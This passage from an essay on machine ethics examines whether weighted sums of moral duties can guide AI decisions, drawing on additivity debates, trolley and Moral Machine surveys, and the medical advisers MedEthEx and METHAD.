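A maximiser must choose the loud party. An ordinary satisficer sets a threshold for the total, for example 4 units, and may choose either the dinner or the party. Lucas and Comstock's condition excludes the party because it causes the neighbour one unit of displeasure, and allows the dinner or the tea.

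Their condition checks only whether each person gains, loses or stays the same. It never uses the last column, so multiplying the neighbour's numbers by a hundred would not change the result. This avoids the problem of finding a common unit. But the condition does not add up gains and losses, and it gives every affected person a veto. Few public decisions could meet it, since even a vaccination campaign that saves thousands of lives gives some people a sore arm.

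Requiring the total only to reach a threshold would still rely on a sum, but it would also permit the surgeon to kill the visitor whenever the result was good enough. Lucas and Comstock don't settle on either version. They start by assuming that agents should prefer whatever they expect to have the best overall consequences, and conclude that machines will have "only the duty to produce the greatest good". Both statements describe maximising, and a maximiser can answer the surgeon's case only as Smart or Hare does.

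### Are intuitions about cases evidence?

The Andersons treat the verdicts that ethicists agree on as data. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons hope that a more precise description of the case will resolve the dispute or at least show where it lies. Tännsjö also starts from considered judgements, but he will give one up for a theory that explains the rest well. Lucas and Comstock treat intuitions as a starting point that later calculation may override, possibly so often that the original duties disappear.

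People once disagreed about whether slavery was wrong, but now they generally agree that it is. Anderson and Anderson offer this as evidence that moral disagreements can be resolved. It is also a strong reason to distrust consensus, since a program trained on the agreed moral judgments of a slave-owning society would have learned to classify slavery as acceptable. By a utilitarian calculation that counted slaves and owners equally, slavery was wrong wherever the slaves' misery exceeded their owners' gains.

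But utilitarians rely on intuitions too. Sidgwick thought it self-evident that one person's good matters no more than another's, and Ex-Ante Pareto persuades people because it seems obviously true. A utilitarian who dismisses people's horror at the surgeon has to explain why these intuitions about principles are more reliable. They may be more reliable because a general principle is less likely to reflect local custom or a vivid detail. But people often accept a principle before they have seen what it implies, and the surgeon's case shows them an implication of maximising.

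Smart, by contrast, thought that ultimate moral principles express attitudes. He could appeal to his readers' benevolence, but if they cared as much about not killing the visitor, he had no further fact to show them. He conceded that perhaps no ethical system appeals to everyone, "or even to the same person in different moods".

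## Do the weights of duties add up?

If harm weighs more than benefit, a weighted sum can imply that a surgeon should not kill the hospital visitor to save five patients. Anyone who relies on such a sum assumes that each duty contributes the same amount to an act's total whatever else is true of the act. If breaking a promise to a certain degree subtracts 3 units at a quiet dinner, it also subtracts 3 at a loud party or a funeral.

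Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, calls reasons "separable" when you can tell what each one weighs without knowing the others. *Separability* illustrates this with a flat. Its size is worth 1 to a tenant, its central location 2 and its rent of £500 a month −1, so the flat is worth 2. The sum is wrong if the values interact, for example if a balcony is worth 1 on a quiet street and nothing above a motorway.

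### When preferences can be written as a sum

The economist Gérard Debreu worked out around 1960 when a ranking can be written as a sum, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook helped make the condition a standard tool of decision analysis. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) states the theorem that an additive function can represent a preference order exactly when the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) explains this condition as meaning that a preference between two alternatives should not depend on the attributes on which they agree.

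Suppose the host promised one guest her favourite dish, but the others would enjoy something else more, and the choice of dish doesn't affect the neighbour's sleep. If the host would keep the promise when the neighbour sleeps soundly, the host must also keep it when the neighbour lies awake.

John Horty's example of an afternoon run, which Keeling discusses, violates the condition. Heat and rain are each a reason not to run, but rain makes heat easier to bear. The runner prefers dry weather on a cool day but may prefer rain on a hot one. Rain would then have to be assigned a negative number on the cool day and a positive number on the hot day, so no single number works for both.

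Checking each attribute separately can't establish that the weights add up. A host might always prefer keeping a promise to breaking it, and more benefit to less, but be willing to break a promise for 2 extra units of benefit when the neighbour is asleep and only for 10 when the neighbour is awake. The amount of benefit that outweighs the promise then depends on the neighbour, which also rules out a sum.

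Independence isn't sufficient for the theorem when there are only two attributes. The theorem also requires levels fine enough for a change in one attribute to offset a change in another, and the Andersons' scale from −2 to 2 is too coarse to guarantee this.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee a fixed weight for each duty. A fixed weight makes every step in a duty's level worth the same, but under the theorem the value of a duty can rise along a curve. Stretching the top of the autonomy scale, which let a sum fit MedEthEx's cases, relied on such a curve. The theorem guarantees only that the sum ranks plans in the right order, so a host who wants to know by how much one plan is better needs further assumptions about strength of preference. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) points out that some applied papers justify an additive function by citing preferential independence,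 without mentioning these assumptions.

Adding scores under uncertainty requires a stronger condition, which *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) calls additive independence. Suppose one coin toss makes a person healthy and wealthy on heads and neither on tails. Another makes the person healthy but poor on heads, and wealthy but ill on tails. Both tosses give a half chance of health and a half chance of wealth, so anyone who adds separate scores for health and wealth must be indifferent between the tosses. Someone who thinks money is worth more to a healthy person will prefer the first toss. The Andersons' formula multiplies by probabilities, so a weighted sum built on it needs additive independence.

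### The additive fallacy

Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ in nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts a pair of cases that James Rachels used this way in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to drown his own young cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. Rachels thought that Jones behaved no better than Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

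In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) objected that this inference assumes the point in dispute. If killing lowers an act's total by k more than letting die does, the difference must be k in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. The case of the cousins suggests that k is 0. But killing the hospital visitor for his organs seems far worse than letting a patient die, which suggests that k is large. If both judgements are right, no single k fits. Kagan concluded that a factor can matter in one context without mattering in another, and asked why moral factors should be added rather than multiplied or combined in some other way.

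Multiplying weights can give a different result from adding them. Suppose that killing scores −10 and letting die scores −5. If self-defence adds 10 to each score, they become 0 and 5, and killing an attacker is still 5 worse than letting him die. If self-defence multiplies each score by 0, the difference disappears. Frances Kamm similarly holds that a property can have different effects in different contexts.

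Some replies reject Rachels's judgement about the cousins. Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if that would bring the child back to life. Warren Quinn's reply is more useful to someone who wants to weight duties. He held that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but this doesn't imply that an unjustified killing is worse than an unjustified letting die. In his analogy, police officers need less justification than ordinary citizens to enter a home, but an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse. A weighted sum compares the acts open to one person, so its weights could measure how much it takes to justify a harm. Smith and Jones each had a far better option, and no plausible weight would excuse either of them.

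In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) thinks that Kagan's criticism succeeds only against a naive kind of addition. Brown's example is Kant's view that happiness makes things better when a virtuous person has it and worse when a vicious person does. Adding a fixed value for happiness cannot reproduce this. But Brown argues that "this person is virtuous" and "this person is happy" overlap as propositions, so adding their values counts the overlap twice. If the parts are chosen so that they don't overlap, a sum can match nearly any set of values for complete outcomes, including Kant's.

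Schwarz gives a simpler version of this defence in *Is value additive?*. He likes cycling and he likes music, but not both at once, because then he can't concentrate on either. Concentration is therefore a third thing he values, and including it makes the values add up again. In Kant's example, the missing item is people getting what they deserve. If this scores +1 for a happy virtuous person or an unhappy vicious one, and −1 otherwise, the sum gives Kant's ranking.

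This defence protects additivity by letting it require very little. Schwarz accepts that, if all else fails, the complete outcome can be the only item on the list, in which case a programmer would gain nothing from adding. Ten features that are each present or absent need only ten weights if they are separable, but otherwise each of their 1,024 combinations might need its own value. The practical question is whether a short list of duties is enough.

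Keeling tests the sum with an example in which two switches, one in London and one in Chicago, control a bomb. It explodes only if the switches are in opposite positions. Both are now up, and at each one a villain is trying to get past the guards and flip it. People should panic if exactly one villain succeeds, but not if both succeed or both fail. Each villain scores 1 for success and −1 for failure, and these scores have weights a and b. The total must then be below zero both when the villains succeed (a + b) and when they fail (−a − b), which is impossible. Keeling grants that a defender can reply, as Schwarz would, that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will explode.

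He therefore turns to more ordinary cases. A shopper who still needs baked beans and a purple scarf should enter a shop if it sells either. A gardener should buy a plant only if it both needs little water and flowers in summer. If each feature scores 1 when present and −1 when absent, having just one of the two features gives a total of 0 in both cases. The shopper should go ahead in such a tie and the gardener should not, so no single rule for ties fits both.

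This threatens the sum less than it seems to, because acts also have drawbacks. Suppose each feature scores 2 when present and 0 when absent. If the effort of entering the shop counts as 1 against doing so, one item is enough. If the drawbacks of the plant count as 3, one feature is too little, but two are enough because they total 4. Keeling limits his dilemma to cases where all such background reasons balance, and he sees no obvious sign that they don't in these examples. But a plant usually has greater drawbacks than entering a shop.

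### Reasons that change with context

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known moral particularist, rejects the assumption behind the sum more thoroughly. In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) separates two claims in Dancy's view. The first is holism about reasons, which holds that a fact that counts for an act in one situation may count against it, or not count at all, in another. The second is that reasons need not combine by addition.

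Berker's course handout *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013) collects Dancy's examples. Having borrowed a book from you is usually a reason to return it, but not if you stole it from the library. Having promised to do something is usually a reason to do it, but not if the promise was extracted by threats. The pleasure an act gives someone usually counts in its favour, but Dancy thinks that Little Joe's pleasure in squashing worms counts against squashing them. Ross, by contrast, thinks that breaking a promise always counts against an act.

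A hedonistic utilitarian will reject the example of the worms, because Joe's pleasure counts in favour of what he does even if the worms feel far more pain. The utilitarian can say that people are disturbed by what the pleasure reveals about Joe. The examples of the promise and the book need a different reply. Berker thinks the most promising one is that Dancy has described only part of the reason. The full reason is that I freely promised, or that I borrowed a book you rightfully own, and that may count the same way in every case. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, adds that Dancy's examples are not of ultimate reasons, and that it is hard to see how causing suffering to a non-rational being could ever fail to count against an act.

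The effect of context can also follow rules. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Its humour is normally a reason to make it, but offensiveness can cancel that reason, and an unduly sombre mood can strengthen it. A programmer could start the humour at 2, multiply by 0 if the remark is offensive and by 1.5 if the mood is sombre, then add the result to everything else. Similarly, a forced promise gets a fidelity level of 0 instead of −1. Holism on its own therefore doesn't rule out the calculation, though whoever sets the levels has more work to do.

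Dancy's second claim would defeat it, since particularists deny that reasons combine according to any finite formula. Berker argues that particularists can't consistently hold both claims, because if no formula connects facts to reasons and none connects reasons to verdicts, it is unclear what "counting in favour" of an act means. Berker's argument does not show that the right formula is a sum. The formula could be any rule that someone could write down, including a learned one like MedEthEx's.

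### How many lives outweigh one killing?

Even if duties are perfectly separable, a weighted sum has the problem that it requires killing one person when this saves enough others. Suppose each life counts as 1 unit and harm weighs six times as much as benefit. Killing one person to save N others then has a value of N − 6, and sparing him has a value of 0. If these are the only two options, killing him is wrong when it saves five people, allowed when it saves six, and required when it saves seven or more.

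If harm weighs w times as much as benefit, the calculation favors killing one person to save N others whenever N is greater than w, so a larger weight raises the limit but does not remove it. A programmer might choose a weight of ten billion, more than the number of people alive, but the same weight applies to small harms. If a life is worth a million bruised arms, saving a thousand lives is worth a billion of them. Bruising one bystander's arm to save those lives would count as ten billion bruised arms and be forbidden.

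Hooker and Kim raise this problem against the Andersons. They imagine a company that sends a manager unjustly accused of fraud to prison by testifying falsely against her, because this will satisfy the media and raise the share price. If 10,000 people gain 1 unit each, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to outweigh their gain, but −2 is enough if there is only one stockholder. Hooker and Kim don't see why the value of her autonomy should depend so heavily on how many people would profit from violating it.

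A defender could score the violation at −10,001 from the start, which would also protect her from a single stockholder. The value of her autonomy would stay the same however many stockholders there were, but 10,002 of them would still outweigh it. The strongest form of the objection is that no fixed score protects her from every number of stockholders, and a score that grows with their number is no longer a fixed weight.

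It also doesn't quite fit the system the Andersons built. The levels Anderson and colleagues used already account for the number of people affected, and they stop at 2. Ten thousand satisfied stockholders would score at most 2 for beneficence, so nobody would need to enter −10,001 to balance them.

### Strict priority, thresholds and capped scores

A cap is one way to keep large numbers from outweighing a duty. The alternatives are to give the duty strict priority, so that other duties matter only when the options satisfy it equally, or to let other duties override it only above some threshold. The table shows when each approach would require the surgeon to kill one person.

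| Rule | To save 5 | To save 7 | To save 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm weighs six times benefit, no cap | No | Yes | Yes |
| Not killing has strict priority | No | No | No |
| Kill only to save at least 1,000 | No | No | Yes |
| Harm weighs six times benefit, levels capped at 2 | No | No | No |

Hooker and Kim propose a form of strict priority. An agent must first discard every plan that violates someone's autonomy or that could not work if everyone with the same reasons adopted it, and then choose the remaining plan with the most expected utility. On their account, violating autonomy means interfering with what another person has coherently decided to do. Suppose a pedestrian has decided to cross once the road is clear. Grabbing the pedestrian is a violation if the road is clear, but not if a car is coming that the pedestrian hasn't noticed, because the pedestrian never decided to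 cross in front of a car. The company's false testimony is ruled out at the first step, no matter how many stockholders it would enrich.

Weights can reproduce strict priority among duties if each duty is scored on a limited number of levels. On a scale of whole numbers from −2 to 2, two acts can differ by at most 4 on any duty. With weights of 25, 5 and 1, a one-point difference on the first duty outweighs any differences on the other two, which add up to at most 4 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 24. No finite weights can do this on a scale without limits.

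Giving one duty strict priority over others causes problems when actions carry risk. Suppose that driving medicine to a hospital will save a thousand patients but carries a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a pedestrian. If the duty not to kill covers expected deaths and has strict priority, the driver must stay at home. Hooker and Kim can avoid this result by counting a violation only when the agent is rationally bound to believe that the plan interferes with someone else's plan. But they then need a threshold for how probable the interference must be before the agent is bound to believe in it.

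Thresholds make the verdict depend on how people divide up their decisions. Suppose an official faces two emergencies and can save 600 people in each by killing one. If killing is permitted only when it saves at least 1,000 lives, both killings are wrong. But if the official treats the emergencies as one decision, killing two people saves 1,200 and is permitted. Requiring 1,000 lives for each person killed would remove the inconsistency, but that amounts to giving each killing a weight of 1,000 in a sum, which yields the same verdict however the official groups the decisions.

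Capping the score for a duty loses information. On the Andersons' scale, the worst violation of non-maleficence scores −2, so killing one person and killing a thousand would get the same score. The student who capped beneficence at 10 had the same problem with the Big-Eaters Club.

A smoother cap would let the score approach a limit without reaching it. If saving N people scores 10N ÷ (N + 5), saving five scores 5, saving seven scores about 5.8, and no number scores 10. A killing that scores −11 is then always wrong, and saving more people is always better than saving fewer. But the first person saved adds about 1.67 and the 5,001st adds about 0.000002, less than 1/800,000 as much, which abandons Bentham's rule that everybody counts for one.

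### Balanced options that weights never choose

Ana has promised to go to a party and also wants to help her brother. Going to the party for the whole evening scores 10 for fidelity and 0 for beneficence. Staying home to help him scores 0 for fidelity and 10 for beneficence. Splitting the evening scores 4 for each, because she loses part of it to travel. Many people would choose the compromise, since it lets nobody down completely.

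No choice of weights gives the compromise the highest score. If fidelity has weight a and beneficence weight b, the two extremes score 10a and 10b, and the compromise scores 4a + 4b. The larger of 10a and 10b is at least their average, 5a + 5b, which is more than 4a + 4b unless both weights are zero. With equal weights of 1, the compromise scores 8 and each extreme scores 10. Making the weights unequal only helps one of the extremes. If the compromise scored 5 on each duty, equal weights would produce a three-way tie. If it scored 6 on each, it would win whenever each weight was less than one and a half times the other.

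On a graph of the two duties, Ana's compromise lies below the straight line joining the extremes. Programmers meet the same limit in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from several rewards at once. Whatever fixed weights they use to combine the rewards, the agent will never settle on a policy below such a line, even if no other policy is better on every reward.

Other rules do choose the compromise. Ana could pick the option whose lower score is highest, which gives 4 for the compromise and 0 for the others, or multiply the scores, which gives 16 against 0. She could also add the square roots of the scores, which gives 2 + 2 = 4 for the compromise and about 3.2 for each extreme. So the limit comes from counting every unit of a duty the same, and a sum with diminishing returns can avoid it.

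A defender of fixed weights can answer that Ana should toss a coin to choose between the extremes, which gives her an expected 5 on each duty instead of the 4 she gets by compromising. If she faced the same choice every week, she could get the same average by alternating, and she would do worse by always compromising. But if she tosses a coin on a single evening, she is certain to let somebody down completely.

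### Counting one harm twice

A sum also goes wrong if it counts the same thing twice. In Brown's extreme case, adding a fact's value to itself gives twice the right answer, which is wrong unless the value is zero.

Using several duties makes it easy to count the same harm twice by accident. A surgeon who kills the visitor injures him and also deprives him of the rest of his life, so a user might enter −1 for non-maleficence and −1 for beneficence. With weights of 6 and 1, the death then counts for 7, and killing him to save seven people is a tie, whereas it would be required if the death were entered only under non-maleficence. If the user always enters deaths under both duties, the only effect is that causing a death has a real weight of 7, which the user can allow for. The verdicts become unreliable when the user enters some harms under two duties and similar harms under one.

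MedEthEx's cases seem to count the same loss under two duties. The death of the patient who refuses an antibiotic counts as a severe harm under non-maleficence and as a large loss of benefit under beneficence. The cancer patient's lost months also count under both. Counting each loss only once would still not make fixed weights fit both cases. If both losses go under non-maleficence, the chemotherapy case requires that duty to weigh more than autonomy, and the antibiotic case requires it to weigh less than three quarters as much as autonomy. The same conflict arises if both losses go under beneficence.

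The simplest remedy is to enter each effect under only one duty, but a broken promise that also hurts someone does seem wrong in two ways. The user therefore has to separate the hurt, which belongs under non-maleficence, from whatever is wrong with breaking a promise that hurts nobody.

### Reasons without exact weights

Some duties may have no exact weight relative to each other. John Broome, whom Keeling quotes, thinks that a number is often too precise to stand for the strength of a reason. He keeps the idea of weighing but allows the weights to be vague. Suppose harm weighs somewhere between four and eight times as much as benefit. Killing one to save three is then wrong at every weight in the range, and killing one to save nine is right. Killing one to save six scores between −2 and 2, so neither killing nor refraining is definitely better.

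This differs from a tie, in which any small bonus would decide between the options. Suppose that killing the visitor would also heal someone's broken arm, worth 0.1. The score would then range from −1.9 to 2.1, and the question would still be undecided. A program with vague weights would sometimes have to report that it has no answer, so it would fail the Andersons' test of completeness. But if the duties really are incommensurable in such cases, an exact answer would be false precision.

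Vague weights don't solve the problem of numbers, since nine lives are still enough. Keeling argues that they don't avoid his dilemma about the shopper and the gardener either. He mentions a restricted view, that reasons add up only when they are comparable. The sum would then be correct for some choices and give no answer for others.

More recently, Chris Tucker has proposed a "dual scale" model, in which each reason has one weight for how far it justifies an act and another for how far it requires it. Suppose a swimmer could save a stranger from a dangerous sea. The stranger's life is a reason for the rescue, with a justifying weight of 10 and a requiring weight of 5. The swimmer's own safety is a reason to stay ashore, with a justifying weight of 8 and a requiring weight of 0. Staying is permissible because its justifying weight of 8 exceeds the rescue's requiring weight of 5, and going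 is permissible because nothing requires the swimmer to stay. The rescue is then admirable but optional, as most people think. If each act had only a single total, both could be right only if the totals tied. A programmer would have to find twice as many numbers for Tucker's model, because each reason needs two weights.

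## Where the weights come from

A plain weighted sum needs one number for each duty, and Tucker's model needs two for each reason. Someone has to supply these numbers. Ross left it to the agent to judge how strongly each duty binds in a given case. The Andersons relied on cases that ethicists agree about. Other researchers survey the public or fit weights statistically to people's past decisions.

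Weights can describe how someone chooses or justify those choices. Suppose the host promised the neighbour quiet before each of ten ordinary parties, but let nine of them run late. With the duty levels used earlier, the weights that best predict the host's behaviour make n + 2f less than 1.1, where n is the weight of harm and f the weight of promises. The neighbour can agree that these weights predict the host's behaviour and still complain, because predicting it doesn't settle whether the host should have kept the promises.

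| Source of the weights | What someone measures | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's judgement | How strongly each duty seems to bind in this case | Misjudging how strongly it really binds |
| Ethicists' consensus | Which act ethicists prefer in described cases | A verdict that ethicists reject |
| Public surveys | How often people choose each option | A skewed sample, or wording that changes the answers |
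| Past decisions | What a committee or person decided | Failing to predict decisions left out of the fitting |

The error is plainly a moral one only in the first row. In the other three rows, a program can make no errors and still give bad advice if the ethicists, the public or the committee were wrong.

### Judging each case

Ross thought that the moral convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" are the data of ethics, as sense-perceptions are the data of natural science. An agent can therefore misjudge a duty's strength. No instrument can measure that strength, so the agent can check the judgement only by reflecting further and comparing it with other people's.

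Anderson and Anderson give an example in which these checks may not help. You have promised to clear your elderly parents' gutters today. As you are leaving, a friend you owe a favour calls to say her car has broken down. Fidelity is a reason to help your parents, gratitude is a reason to help your friend, and beneficence is a reason to help both. Some people will have no intuition about this case, those who do may disagree, and a machine has no intuition to consult.

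### Are ethicists' intuitions reliable?

The Andersons rely on ethicists because they believe that long, careful thought about ethics produces expertise, and that ordinary people are therefore unlikely to be the best judges of a dilemma.

Hooker and Kim object that moral intuitions change with morally irrelevant features of a situation, and that professionals' intuitions are not significantly different from anyone else's. People are building driverless cars partly because human error causes so many crashes. If human moral intuition is unreliable too, they argue, engineers should not build it into the machine. They also reject the Andersons' advice to keep machines out of areas where ethicists disagree, because a machine may end up in a situation where doing nothing is also a choice.

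Their evidence about professionals is indirect. They cite a review by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, but acknowledge in a footnote that it covers whether ethicists live up to their beliefs, not whether their intuitions are sound. An ethicist who eats meat despite thinking it wrong may still have sound intuitions about whether it is wrong.

In 2012 Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which people read a set of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as those of two comparison groups. The order also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In 2015 they found that philosophers were no less susceptible than other academics to the order and wording of familiar puzzles such as the trolley problem. Asking people to pause and reflect did not reduce the effects, and philosophers who reported expertise on those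 issues were no less affected.

These results support Hooker and Kim on stability, at least for puzzles of this kind. They do not show that philosophers are unreliable about every case, and few people would change their minds about torturing someone for fun because of the question they were asked just before. But easy cases do little to determine a weight. A firm verdict that the host may break the promise for the farewell party, with its tenfold extra benefit, shows only that n + 2f is less than 11. Narrowing that range requires verdicts about closer cases, where question order is probably more likely to matter.

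### The reply from reflective equilibrium

Defenders of intuition can reply that people don't have to accept every intuition. In Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, when a principle conflicts with a judgement about a case, people revise whichever seems less secure. Rawls also started only from considered judgements, which people make with confidence and without fear or a personal stake in the answer.

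Suppose the host judges it wrong to break the promise for a party with 1.1 extra units of benefit, right for one with 2.2, and wrong for one with 3.3. Each party would disturb the neighbour equally. The second verdict requires n + 2f to be below 2.2, and the third requires it to be above 3.3, so no weights fit both. GenEth would prompt for a feature that distinguishes the two parties. In reflective equilibrium, the host could also withdraw the third verdict, perhaps after realising that it followed a quarrel with one of the guests.

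This reply is stronger for Rawls's method than for MedEthEx, which treats the ethicists' verdicts as fixed. But the 2012 result is a problem even for Rawls's method, because the order of the cases affected both the principles and the verdicts, and each is supposed to correct the other. One remedy is to show the cases to different ethicists in different orders and keep only the verdicts that don't change with the order. That would remove the effects of order, but not a prejudice that all the ethicists share.

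Hooker and Kim want to avoid the problem by testing whether an agent's reasons are consistent. Suppose a shopper steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would lock its watches away and nobody could get away with it, so his reasons fail the test. The test needs no weights, but its result depends on how someone describes the reasons. An ambulance driver who uses the siren to reach a meeting with his boss might pass if his reason covers only meetings with bosses, since few drivers are in that position. Hooker and Kim reply that his real reason is more general, namely that he wants to be on time. That is plausible, but a programmer still has to judge what a person's real reasons are.

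### Asking the public

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Its website, which ran in ten languages, showed a driverless car heading for an unavoidable accident. Visitors chose whether the car should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each group had one to five characters.

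Visitors answered 13 dilemmas per session. One was entirely random, and two focused on each of six features: species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The site also varied whether sparing a group required the car to swerve, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. With about 26 million possible dilemmas, the researchers could estimate the effect of each feature averaged over all the others.

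The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing old ones. Since the car spares one group or the other, visitors spared the young about 74.5 per cent of the time.

That figure is not yet a weight, because it is an average that combines how strongly people hold a preference with how many people hold it. Visitors would produce the same figure if each of them favoured the young about three times in four, or if 49 per cent always spared the young and the rest chose at random. The figure also does not directly show how many older pedestrians would balance one child, which a programmer using a weighted sum would need to know.

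The researchers grouped the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents into three clusters:

- **Western:** North America and many European countries.
- **Eastern:** many Asian and Islamic countries, including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The preference for the young was much weaker here.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for the young was stronger here, as was the preference for women and for fit people, while the preference for humans over pets was weaker.

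According to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, a strong preference for saving the larger group was far more common in the Western cluster than in the other two clusters. Awad and colleagues found that people in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally, and that people in more unequal countries distinguished more between characters of high and low status. A self-driving car that gave age the same weight worldwide would match public opinion poorly in both Japan and Brazil.

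The visitors chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample of any country. The site also told them exactly who would die, which a real car could not know. Better sampling and more realistic dilemmas would describe public opinion more accurately, but would not show that cars should follow that opinion. A German government commission ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age, which directly conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the data. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall calls it unethical to put dogs ahead of criminals, as some respondents did, and his standard for judging that choice must come from outside the survey.

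### What the question does to the answer

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the Moral Machine made people look more discriminatory than they are because it did not let them choose to treat everyone equally. They gave one group of British and American participants a forced choice and another group a third option of equal treatment. In the choice between men and women, 87.7 per cent of the first group saved the women, while 97.9 per cent of the second group chose equal treatment.

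In their reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. When Bigman and Gray reworded the third option in a later study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. The Moral Machine had also let visitors set a slider for each feature, with equal treatment in the middle. The slider settings of 585,531 users clearly differed from the earlier choices on only one feature, social status. People had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment on the slider.

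Most of the original preferences, including the one for the young, persisted when the method changed. The result for status is harder to interpret, because a weight fitted to the dilemmas would match people's choices, but the same people would reject it as a policy.

People may also answer the same question differently on another day. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants chose, in ten sessions over two weeks, who should receive a kidney. The options had the same relevant features across sessions, but models fitted to different sessions gave significantly different predictions.

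### Estimating weights from three trolley cases

A second survey on the Moral Machine website shows how weights can be calculated from frequencies. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) gave 70,000 people three versions of the trolley problem, each with one person's death saving five. In Switch, diverting the trolley kills a worker on another track. In Loop, the diverted trolley would loop back and hit the five, but the worker's body stops it. In Footbridge, someone has to push a large man in front of the trolley.

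Suppose the probability of choosing the sacrifice depends on its weighted total v, by the S-shaped formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−v). A total of 0 then gives a probability of one half, and larger totals bring it closer to 1. Working backwards from the average share of people in each country who chose the sacrifice gives these totals, which are calculated here for illustration:

| Case | Chose the sacrifice | Estimated total |
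|---|---|---|
| Switch | 81% | 1.45 |
| Loop | 72% | 0.94 |
| Footbridge | 51% | 0.04 |

If people weighed only deaths against lives saved, the three totals would be the same. The drop of about 0.5 from Switch to Loop estimates the weight against using someone's body to save the others. The further drop of 0.9 in the third case estimates the combined effect of pushing him by hand and any other differences from Loop. The weight of a life saved cannot be estimated from these cases, because the number saved is always five.

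The cases ranked in the same order in every country, with Switch most acceptable and Footbridge least, but the level of support for the sacrifice varied. It was much higher in the United States than in China or Japan, and higher where people find it easy to form new relationships, with a correlation of 0.67 in the Switch case. Awad and colleagues suggest that where friends are hard to replace, people avoid opinions that make them look untrustworthy. If they are right, part of the estimated weight of harm reflects the social cost of seeming callous, which is not a reason for or against the sacrifice itself. The sample was also skewed, because about a third of the participants were young, college-educated men.

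### METHAD and past decisions

Meier, Hein and colleagues built METHAD, a medical adviser, at the Technical University of Munich and described it in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (2022). METHAD advises on whether to carry out a medical intervention in many kinds of case, including abortion, consent by minors and the withdrawal of life support, whereas MedEthEx covered only refusals of treatment.

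The team needed cases with known answers, so they took 69 from published collections. Where a collection gave no preferred solution, the team's own ethicists specified what a clinical ethics committee would most likely decide. METHAD's weights therefore reflect both published answers and predictions about committees. The team rejected court judgements as a source because judges consider factors irrelevant to medical ethics, and public surveys because no survey could cover the detail of a clinical case.

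A user enters up to 20 facts about the case, such as the likely gain in life expectancy, the risk of side effects, and how well the patient can make decisions. These feed into a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network with 21 nodes and 54 weighted connections. Some nodes stand for facts and others for beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy. The team left out justice because health systems disagree about what a fair distribution is. Each node multiplies its inputs by the connection weights, adds them up, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve. The network repeats this until the numbers settle. A final output of at least 0.5 counts as a recommendation to go ahead.

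A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the weights affect the recommendation. Suppose a treatment has a benefit of 0.9 with a connection weight of 3, and the patient's competent refusal has a level of 1 with a weight of −2. The total is 2.7 − 2 = 0.7, which the formula from the trolley cases converts to 0.67, so the program recommends treatment. If the refusal has a weight of −4 instead, the total is −1.3 and the output is 0.21, so the program recommends respecting the refusal.

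The team found the weights with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. It starts with random sets of connection weights and keeps those whose outputs come closest to the known answers. It combines these to produce a new generation, adds occasional random changes, and repeats until the results are good enough or stop improving.

To test METHAD on cases it had not seen, the team trained it on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, with three different splits and ten runs of each. It agreed with the textbooks and ethicists in 92 per cent of training cases and 75 per cent of test cases. Agreement varied widely by type of case:

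| Type of case | Cases | Agreement on test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and adult consent | 13 | 75% |
| Pregnancy, abortion and beginning of life | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

Each test set had only about 23 cases, so 75 per cent means roughly 17 right and six wrong. How good that is depends on how often the correct answer was "treat". If it was correct in 60 per cent of cases, a program that always recommended treatment would score 60 per cent.

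The high score for refusals came after a correction. At first, METHAD's output for treating competent patients against their will was 0.3 to 0.6 too high. Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, explains that in most training cases the patient wanted the treatment that would help. Autonomy and beneficence then favour the same act, so a fitting method cannot determine which of them decided the case. The team added variations of cases in which autonomy was decisive, and the recommendations improved. The ethicists therefore already knew which answer they wanted and changed the data until the program gave it. Changing the data was reasonable if they were right about competent refusals, but it shows that the past decisions alone did not supply the weight of autonomy.

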